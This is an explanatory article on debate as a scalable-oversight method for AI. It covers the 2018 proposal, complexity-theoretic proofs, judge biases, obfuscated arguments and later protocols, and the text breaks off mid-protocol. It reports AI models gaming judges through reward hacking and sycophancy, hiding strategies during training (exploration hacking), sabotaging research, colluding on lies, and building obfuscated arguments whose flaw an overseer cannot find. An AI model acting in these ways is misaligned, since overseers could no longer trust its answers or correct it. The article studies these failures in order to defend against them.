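# Debate as a method for overseeing AI: what it takes to set up and how quickly it could be used

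## The oversight problem and how a debate is run

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems accurately on work that is too hard for the supervisor to check alone, a problem now called scalable oversight. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI. The winner of each debate earns a reward, so if honest argument is the surest way to win, training should produce honest systems.

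### Why a judge's approval is a weak training signal

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works. The model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. What the model learns therefore depends on where the score comes from. A computer can score answers to a maths problem with a known answer, or a program with a set of tests.

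A lot of valuable work has no such check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. Given a question and perhaps some data sources, the agent makes many choices that have several defensible options. It also has to respect rules that aren't in its instructions, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the analysis around the most surprising one. No automatic test covers that, and an expert who reads the finished paper could easily miss it, since the discarded statistics need not appear there.

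Developers rely on judgement for work of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the main model then trains against those predictions. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's verdicts are the reward. Human ratings are expensive, and developers usually collect them in advance, so they fit the model less and less well as it changes during training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that machine ratings are easier to exploit.

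A more serious problem is that a model can learn to exploit its judge, and this affects human judges too. Training pushes a model towards whatever the judge approves, and the judge may approve a wrong answer that looks right. The model can then gain reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the usual results. They add that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. This is the case when a developer grades a new model with last year's model, or when a person grades a system that knows more than they do.

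OpenAI encountered a mild version of the oversight problem in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought the user ratings had probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good.

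It is harder to say how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long story. They reported that after RLHF, the checkers accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often. That figure deserves little weight because the experiment's code was faulty. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), found that it cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases, and that the reward model never saw the stories. They fixed these faults, switched to a newer base model and reran one setting, without the human checkers. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and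 the reward hacking disappeared. They still regard the incentive to mislead as real. The faulty setup illustrates the problem, because a judge who cannot see the evidence can only reward answers for sounding good.

### The 2018 game

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by asking what a person can still do as tasks get harder. Some tasks a person can demonstrate. Others a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. Beyond that, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, although they would see it once somebody pointed it out. The objection may itself be flawed, and so may the reply to the objection. Debate lets this chain of criticism run until it reaches something the judge can decide. In its simplest form the game goes as follows:

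1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge needs a rule for step 4, and the paper suggests "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

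AI debate differs from a school debating contest or a trial in two ways. First, nobody assigns the sides, so no debater has to defend a falsehood, and both can argue for the truth if that is how to win. (Many later experiments do assign sides, to guarantee a disagreement to judge.) Second, a debater can win by demonstrating a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, even if the rest go unanswered, whereas a competitive debater loses marks for leaving points unanswered.

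The paper's worked example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. This answer is hard to assess on its own, because there may be a better destination that nobody has mentioned. Bob, the second debater, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge would now side with him. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought of the passport and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge leans towards Bali again.

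The judge felt able to decide after Bob's first answer and again after Alice's objection, but was missing something both times. The debate therefore continues until one debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind and resigns, even if the judge already feels certain.

All the things Alice and Bob could have said form a tree, with a branch for every possible reply. If each statement allowed ten sensible replies, six statements in a row would give a million different debates. The full reason why one destination is best lies in that whole tree, which no judge could read. The judge reads a single path, but that path is evidence about the rest because each debater chose every step in order to win. If there were a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, Alice should have used it, so when the passport objection fails, the judge has reason to discount the objections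 she passed over too. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation. An amateur who watches one game between two experts and looks at the final score still has fair evidence about who played better.

This reasoning depends on the players' skill, because if Alice is weak and overlooks the best objection, Bob's win is little evidence for Bali. Even the example bends the rule slightly, since a perfect player in Alice's place would have foreseen the expedited passport and not raised the objection. Because a debate follows a single path, it is also rigid in a way that people would find odd in conversation. If Alice hears "Bali" and replies "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should lose even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. This rule makes sense for training, where the aim is to teach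 Alice to open with Hawaii next time.

The same device can be used when answers are too long for the judge to read. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving imagined two debaters who each write a book of several hundred pages. If one hides a malicious argument in the middle, the other only has to point to that passage, and the judge can decide without reading either book.

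### The central claim and what has to follow from it

The whole proposal depends on the claim that, in the debate game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the interview, Irving illustrated this with a debate, judged by someone who does not know the field, about whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. A debater who misstates what NP means loses at once, because the opponent can cite an encyclopedia. A more careful liar says that a suitable quantum algorithm exists, and the opponent asks for it. Nobody knows of one, so the liar must either back down or invent one. The opponent can then question the invented algorithm until the error is narrowed to a piece of algebra that the judge can check by hand or with software. The liar has to add specific claims at each stage, which gives the opponent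 more to attack.

Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings but not others. It can fail if a sound refutation doesn't persuade the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) stress in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that people lean on prior beliefs and biases, which an advanced AI system may learn to exploit. The claim can also fail if a liar can build an argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find (an "obfuscated argument").

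Where the claim does hold, three further hopes apply. One is that both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in all of the game's equilibria, the states in which neither debater can win more often by changing only its own strategy. The paper supports this hope with a proof about idealised players and a toy experiment on images of handwritten digits.

Another hope is that training can get close to such an equilibrium and stay there, since even an honest equilibrium would be of no practical use if training could not hold it. The proposed method is self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go and chess. Self-play keeps the two sides evenly matched and makes the opponent harder to beat as the model improves. But it worked in board games without any theory of why it should stabilize, and Irving and colleagues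 describe how it might fail to in debate. Both debaters might learn to be honest and, with no lies left to catch, forget how to catch them. One could then go back to lying and win for a while.

The remaining hope is that debate can produce systems as strong as those from unrestricted training, since many developers would otherwise skip it. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that announced the method, concedes that debaters use more computation than a model trained to answer directly, and that less safe methods that use less computation might therefore win out.

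### Training with debates, answering without them

Debate is a way to produce a reward for training, so a finished model does not have to debate. It can stop after step 2 of the game and give its answer. A model that has had to defend its opening answers throughout a long training should have learned to open with answers that survive attack. Irving mentioned stronger options in the interview. The system could debate itself a thousand times before it commits to an answer, or a person could judge a few debates on a very important question. He preferred to use such systems for slow, deliberate work where an extra minute of debate is acceptable.

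Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. The 2018 proposal used the same method as RLHF. People judge some of the debates, a model learns to predict their verdicts, and its predictions are used to reward the debaters in most of the others. The developer can check how reliable the model is by comparing its verdicts with people's on the same debates. This approach assumes that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so that a modest model can learn to judge from a modest amount of data. Irving called this an unresolved concern. If the model had to reach human-level judgement before the debaters could start training, the developer would first have to solve the alignment problem for the judge.

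Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a current version of debate that uses an AI judge and no human verdicts. One model plays both a solver, which answers a maths problem, and a critic, which looks for faults in the solution. A smaller model, which does not change during training, judges the exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Unlike in the 2018 rules, only one side proposes an answer, but the two sides' rewards are still opposed and the model still plays against itself.

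### Three uses with different demands

Debate can serve as an aid to a judge, as a training method, or as part of the argument that a system is safe, and the question of how quickly it could be deployed has a different answer for each. (The "multi-agent debate" that developers use to improve accuracy is a different technique: several models exchange answers with no judge, and most of the gain comes from a simple majority vote, according to *Debate or Vote* (2025).)

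**Inference-time debate** uses existing models without training them on the debate's outcome. Someone writes instructions for the debaters, runs the exchange and passes the transcript to a judge. Elasky and colleagues did this with programming problems and logic puzzles. A critic read the solver's answer and agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge then ruled on whether the answer was correct. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and nobody replies. Carro and colleagues treat consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, since in both the supervisor hears only one side. A judge might do better just from reading more explanation, so a gain over consultancy suggests that the opposition itself helped. Inference-time debate needs a critic that sees faults the judge would miss, and a judge able to make use of them. The argument from equilibria gives it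 little support, because the debaters get no reward for winning and argue however their earlier training and their instructions lead them to.

**Debate training** uses the judge's verdicts to reward the debaters. The developer needs access to the model's weights, a reinforcement learning system that can handle two opposed roles, and a judge that can deliver verdicts in bulk. The judge's mistakes also matter more than in a one-off debate. If an argument misleads the judge once in a fixed set of transcripts, the result is one wrong verdict. In training, that argument is rewarded, so the debaters will produce more like it.

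A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines what such an argument would be for an AI research agent inside an AI company, where the danger is that the agent sabotages research, for instance by producing false results. Besides training the agent successfully, the developer must show that training came close to an equilibrium, that systems at such an equilibrium make mistakes in no more than a small, known share of cases, that continued training keeps this share small during use, and that this many mistakes would not cause serious harm in that setting.

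Unlike the other uses of debate, claiming that training has reached equilibrium requires ruling out exploration hacking. This is when a model avoids certain strategies during training so that they never earn reward and are never reinforced. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about. Win rates from self-play cannot rule this out, because one copy of the model still wins when both hold back.

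## What debate can prove when both sides play perfectly

The 2018 proof by Irving and colleagues covers only an idealised debate, in which the judge can do only quick checks and the two debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a bad move. They used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to work out which questions the judge would get right. Under these conditions, the judge can settle a vast range of questions that, as far as anyone knows, it could never answer alone. Real judges and models don't fully meet the conditions, and many of the concerns in the paper are about what happens when they don't.

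### Each round adds a quantifier

The class P is, roughly, the set of problems that a computer can solve quickly. Formally, a problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question.

NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group in an instant by looking up all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying them all.

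PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a computer can reuse memory, even a small memory allows a very long calculation. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE.

Irving's team replaced the human judge with H, a program that runs in polynomial time and outputs true or false. What H can decide about a question q depends on how many statements the debaters make first. In the table, the quantifiers ∃ and ∀ mean "there is" and "for all".

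| Statements | The answer is "yes" when | Class | Comparable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| n (fixed) | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | games of variable length |

With one statement, Alice gives x, for instance a list of 300 mutual friends, and the judge checks it. With two, the formula is "there is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) is true", which means Alice has an opening statement that the judge still accepts after any reply Bob could make. Two statements are enough to find the best holiday destination if the judge can compare any two, because Alice can win only by opening with the best one. Each further statement adds a quantifier, and if the number of statements may grow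 polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge H so that perfect play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. The two-line proof uses the textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁), which is true exactly when the answer to q is yes. Alice chooses the values that follow each ∃, and Bob chooses the values that follow each ∀. Alice can force a win if the formula is true, and Bob can if it is false, so under perfect play the judge can read the answer from who wins.

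*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches why the textbook result holds. A computer with, say, 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so it can run for about 10³⁰ steps before it has to repeat a state. Alice claims that the run ends in "yes" and states what the memory contains halfway through. Bob says which half of the run contains an error, and Alice then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half. After about 100 halvings, a single step remains, which the judge can check. Li and colleagues trace the idea to work on computation by Chandra and others in 1981, long before AI debate.

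However, nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P. If the two were equal, the judge could in principle work out every answer alone in polynomial time, and debate would add nothing. Even the narrower question of whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believes they differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Anthropic had just proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but, as Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that result leaves open whether an ordinary computer can solve counting problems in polynomial time.

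### Counting primes by halves

The 2018 paper's main example is counting the primes among numbers of up to n bits. A computer can quickly test whether one number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to test. Even the best methods for counting the primes up to x take roughly √x steps, according to *A Note on Algorithms for Computing $p_n$* (2025). For 200-bit numbers, that is about 10³⁰ steps. A judge who can only add, subtract and test single numbers can still determine the count by watching a debate.

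Take the numbers below 16, which include six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice claims there are seven. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures have to add up to seven, or the judge will see the error at once. Since the total is wrong, the figure for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks that half, and Alice has to split it again:

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's claim | How Alice splits her claim | Bob picks |
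|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 | 2 in 8–11, 1 in 12–15 | 8–11 |
| 8–11 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 8–9, 1 in 10–11 | 8–9 |
| 8–9 | 0 | 1 | 8 is not prime, 9 is prime | 9 |

After four halvings, the judge only has to check whether 9 is prime. It is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. She could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, for example by claiming five primes below 8, but Bob would then have picked the half containing that error. If she had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no wrong half to pick and she would have won the final check, so her best opening is the true count.

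Doubling the range adds only one round, so 200-bit numbers need 200 halvings. The same procedure works for a simulation with an enormous number of steps, as long as the judge can check a single step and the simulation involves no randomness.

Brown-Cohen's team showed that the judge has to read very little of a debate. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down every intermediate bit of a calculation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from the bits before it. If there are a million bits, Bob needs about 20 bits to identify one. The judge reads those, then the suspect bit and the two it depends on. In general, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The paper gives an example of around 20 bits for a million-bit question, though the theorem allows several times as many for harder problems. This is encouraging because human time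 is limited. But these debaters have unlimited computing power too, and checking one step of a formal calculation is far easier than judging a disputed sentence.

### The judge has to be right about the last step

Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. They infer from it that a weak judge need not limit how capable the debaters become. For this to be true of a real debate, five conditions must hold at least roughly. The most obvious one concerns the judge.

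In the theory, the judge H never makes a mistake. A real judge has to be right about the small final claim and also let it decide the debate. Alice is supposed to win if she exposes one misleading point by Bob, but if Bob has also made an emotionally powerful point, the judge may still believe that one. The paper suggests giving judges explicit instructions to prevent this.

People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. The paper proposes several remedies:

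- take a majority vote of several judges
- give more weight to people who test as better judges
- word the instructions so that judges think about what is known, not what they believe
- train judges, or let them improve with practice
- find out which questions people judge badly, and don't trust debate on those.

A majority vote removes only some errors. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if all five share a bias, they will all make the same mistake. In later theory, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also separates noise in human answers, which enough samples can average out, from systematic error. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, points out that biased evaluators can produce systematic error.

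The judge may also not know the concepts being debated. The 2018 paper describes a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8. Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they argue until one inference is left. For example, both might accept that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice might deny that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that she is wrong. She also cannot switch to another line of the proof, because she named Lemma 23.8 as the first mistake.

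This example is likely to make readers uneasy, as the paper notes, and with good reason. A debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw, and in a debate of 100 statements the judge may be able to follow only three at a time. The theorem still holds for such a judge, but people may make more mistakes when they see so little of the debate. A very capable debater might also try to manipulate the judge. As a defence, the paper proposes keeping statements short, so that manipulation takes several turns and the opponent has a chance to expose it.

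### The debaters have to be strong and evenly matched

An honest Alice can win the prime game only if she knows the true counts, and finding them for 200-bit numbers would take her about 10³⁰ steps. The theorem assumes she has unlimited computing power, so she can always find them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls that assumption too strong. When debaters have limited computing power, obfuscated arguments become possible.

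The debaters also need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Self-play largely prevents this, but one side may still gain from speaking first or last. In the experiment with handwritten digits, two debaters saw an image hidden from the judge, a small image classifier, and took turns revealing one pixel at a time. One argued for the true digit and the other tried to make the judge get it wrong. With four pixels revealed in total, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when it moved second and only 51.0% when it moved first. Requiring the liar to name one false digit in advance made lying harder and almost removed the effect of turn order, with the honest debater winning 86.7% of games when it moved second and 83.8% when it moved first.

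If speaking order still gives one debater an advantage, the two could speak simultaneously, or they could debate each question twice and swap places, which doubles the judge's reading. A third option is to give the disadvantaged debater extra points, as Go gives the second player 6.5, but the judge would then have to give scores and not just name a winner. The paper also suggests letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which should make a deliberate lie easy to detect, though not necessarily easy to refute.

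### Training has to come close to perfect play

The theorem covers only perfect play, and mistakes become more likely as a debate gets longer. Suppose Alice has hidden one false count among true ones, and at each halving Bob has a 99% chance of picking the half that contains it. After one wrong pick he can no longer catch her, since everything she goes on to claim about that half can be true. He therefore catches her in 96% of debates with four halvings, but in only 13% of debates with 200. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near the equilibrium would miss some arguments without trying to mislead, but concede that this is "far from a solid argument".

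One suggested way to stop honest debaters from forgetting how to catch lies is to keep a pool of opponents from earlier in training, so that the debaters keep facing liars. This doesn't always work, and it isn't always needed. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used such a pool, but later versions did not.

Rewarding debaters only for winning also gives a debater who will probably lose a reason to gamble on a misleading claim. If the judge gave graded scores instead, with Alice's gain still equal to Bob's loss, a gamble that made her position worse on average would lower her expected score. Rewarding both debaters whenever both appear honest would allow them to collude on lies that agree with each other.

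A developer can at least check whether debates are reaching a conclusion by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the last statements still change which side the judge favors, the method isn't working.

### The judge has to be able to trust what the debaters reveal

Some questions involve more material than a judge could read, such as the whole internet or a ten-gigapixel image of the sky. The debaters can then reveal small parts of it, provided that they cannot fake those parts. Debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden. In practice, software should fetch each quotation from the source so that debaters cannot invent it.

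The judge may need to see very little. OpenAI built a website where two people looked at a photo of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a judge who couldn't see it. Each could reveal one pixel. If one player says that a certain pixel is green, the other can reveal it and win if that is a lie, so the judge can believe a claim that the other player leaves unchallenged. In informal games, the team found it extremely difficult to lie.

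The rules on what debaters can reveal also matter. With six pixels, debate raised the digit judge's accuracy from 59.4%, its score on random pixels, to 88.9%. Most of the lies that still succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving's team thought this was probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The honest debater couldn't show an empty spot where an 8 would have had a line.

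### The question has to break into checkable parts

If a count of the primes in a range is wrong, the count for at least one half of the range must also be wrong. Many real questions don't divide this cleanly, because the answer depends on weighing several pieces of weak evidence. One debater could summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues are confident that this works when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, and unsure otherwise. For arguments from probability, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated that confidence. Li and colleagues later studied how much a conclusion can depend on individual parts before debaters of limited power can no longer find the false part.

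Some questions will be too hard to settle in the time available. The judge should then reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend that position. For example, Alice might say that a 100-move debate is too short to decide who wins a board game. She and Bob then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay him. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has proved her wrong. A developer would notice debaters pleading ignorance all the time. It would be harder to notice a debater who gave a confident answer instead of admitting ignorance, if the opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

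### Amplification

Another training method, amplification, also breaks questions into parts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) describes a process in which a person who cannot answer a question directly splits it into subquestions. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, so its copies can help with harder questions in later rounds.

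Irving and colleagues thought of debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they regard the two as roughly equivalent. PSPACE can be defined using either adversarial games of polynomial length, as in debate, or recursion of polynomial depth, as in amplification, where problems are repeatedly split into smaller ones. In theory, then, the two methods should be able to answer similar questions.

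Amplification and debate differ in who decides what to examine next. A person, or a model trained on that person's subquestions, decides in amplification, while an opponent looking for a mistake decides in debate. Debate has an advantage when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to know which ones matter. For example, to choose among 1,000 holiday destinations, amplification needs about ten levels of pairwise comparisons. In debate, one debater names the destination they claim is best, and the other can refute the claim only by naming a better one. Amplification can gain the same advantage if the developer trains the model that writes the subquestions to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

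## False arguments that nobody can refute, and the protocols built against them

Bob wins the prime-counting debate because he always knows which half of the range contains the false count, and knowing this takes unlimited computing power. A real debater might know that Alice's total is wrong without knowing where the error is.

*Debate update* (2020) describes experiments in which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, tested the method on physics puzzles, with people as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had already repaired several other weaknesses in the rules, but they had no fix for this one.

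### How to hide a false step

Alice can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. She picks a claim related to the answer she has to defend. The claim should probably be true if her answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. It should also sound like something an honest debater would say. She then argues that the claim is true and that it supports her answer. If her answer is wrong, one of these two statements is probably false, but neither she nor Bob can tell which. She splits each statement in the same way, and keeps going.

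In formal logic, the trick hides exactly one false statement. To defend a false statement F, Alice picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one. To split any claim X further, she picks a new 50/50 statement B and claims both that B implies X and that if B implies X, then X is true. If X is true, both of these claims are true, but if X is false, exactly one of them is false.

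Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. Suppose Bob loses unless he points to the false one. He can only guess, so he wins one debate in 1,024, and Alice gets the reward in 99.9% of the debates in which she lies. A true answer would earn her at most 0.1% more, and she would first have to work out what it was. Bob loses almost every time even though he is right to object, so training gives him hardly any reason to be right.

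Reversing the rule doesn't help. If Bob could win by insisting that there must be an error somewhere, he could defeat any long argument, including a true one. The judge learns little from checking a few steps, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is nearly every step of the dishonest one. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 973 of the 1,024 claims. Even a judge who is 99.9% sure of each claim, with independent doubts, should be only 36% sure that all 1,024 are true. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a single statement to side with the honest debater. They thought that was probably unreasonable.

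Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A liar who says it has no factors can split the claim into "no factor below X" and "no factor above X". Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could reliably say which, he could factor the number by repeating the choice on smaller and smaller ranges.

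Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this lie to succeed, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard and that checking a primality test is much easier. Bob's failure to find an error would then be only weak evidence that the argument was correct. In the physics debates, the judge had no similar way to recognize a dishonest argument, because honest ones were also long and depended on many steps. An expert might feel that the dishonest argument took a suspiciously messy approach to the problem, but that feeling came from having solved many similar problems, and the expert couldn't turn it into steps that a layperson could check.

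### What the discovery ruled out

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking it at random would probably expose a flaw. The argument must be either small or robust enough that its conclusion fails only when many of its steps fail. This is far less than the 2018 theorem promised. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, debate covers roughly the class MA instead of PSPACE. In MA, one side writes out a whole proof of polynomial length and a judge who can flip coins checks it. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification that is small or robust enough.

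Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, was less troubled. In an online discussion, he wrote that there had never been good reason to believe debate or amplification would scale indefinitely, so he didn't understand why many people had changed their views so much. He didn't expect the problem to be a big obstacle for a while in alignment research, which was among the tasks that interested him most. He also expected oversight methods of this kind to provide much, though not all, of what is needed to align a model that does such research at roughly human level.

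Leike's reply is a forecast about timing, and he gave no evidence on how often obfuscation arises in research. His forecast is most plausible for work such as experiment code, where a critic can often run the program and show the bug. It is less plausible for a long argument that a new system is safe, where the conclusion may depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, such as puzzles about icebergs and a ball on a string.

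### Writing out every step

One way to stop Alice from hiding a flaw is to make her write everything down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses an imbalance in the 2018 protocol, where the honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps to be sure of winning, while the liar can quickly make up a false intermediate result. In doubly-efficient debate, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, the honest debater does only slightly more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge does very little.

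*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post by members of the team, describes a basic version that works like the debate over a million-bit calculation. Alice writes out all her work, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Each step is simple enough for a person to check, so Bob can find any error by checking them all. If there are a million steps, this takes him about as much work as Alice did.

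The theory treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question with yes or no. The debaters predict its answers from what they have learned about people. Only the judge's questions go to actual people and use up their time. Complexity theorists had already shown that a weak judge can check a single powerful prover, but their proofs rely on knowing exactly how the computation works, and the general results are false for computations that consult a black box. A second debater makes up for this by pointing to the error in the first one's argument.

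People don't all give the same answer, so Alice has to predict what share would agree with her. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn and is told to leave out those with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves one out and estimates a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. If Bob challenges her, human raters judge the study, and she wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

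If Bob accepts the 75%, the review still needs a yes or a no before it can continue, and neither debater should be able to choose which. So each picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, the result is 0.33, which is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. The result is fair as long as at least one of them picked at random.

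Small distortions could still add up. Suppose the review depends on 1,000 judgements and Alice shifts each probability by a tenth of a percentage point. No practical survey of raters would detect a single shift, but together they could reverse the conclusion. The theorem therefore requires a Lipschitz condition, which means that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. The method saves work only if K is small compared with the square root of the number of steps.

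For a task of T steps, the honest debater's work then grows in proportion to K² × T log T. The number of human answers grows with K² and doesn't depend on T. Whichever answer is right, the honest side wins at least 60% of debates against any opponent. Taking the majority result of 101 independent debates would raise this to about 98%.

The number of human answers can be enormous even if it doesn't grow. With the constants in the published protocol, a single challenge would take about 20 million samples of human judgement even if K were 1. Anyone running the protocol would have to use far fewer raters and accept a weaker guarantee. The team also proved the theorem, with somewhat different constants, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

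The bigger limitation is the length of the written record. A model may reach an answer in a thousand steps by using shortcuts it learned in training, while a version that a person could follow might take a million. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a way to shorten the record. Alice writes down only the thousand steps, Bob disputes one, and she expands that one into a thousand smaller steps that a person can check, so she writes 2,000 steps in total. But a person can't check the original thousand steps, and Bob may not be able to either, so the obfuscated arguments problem returns if a step is wrong and he doesn't know which.

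### Asking Bob for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the shortcut of expanding only one part of the argument, but gives Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the false subclaim. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
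2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right. She also splits her claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the subclaims.
4. The rules compare his first estimate with what his new estimates imply. If the first was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same number. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses points.
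5. Alice picks one subclaim to continue with, and Bob's estimate for it becomes the one in dispute.
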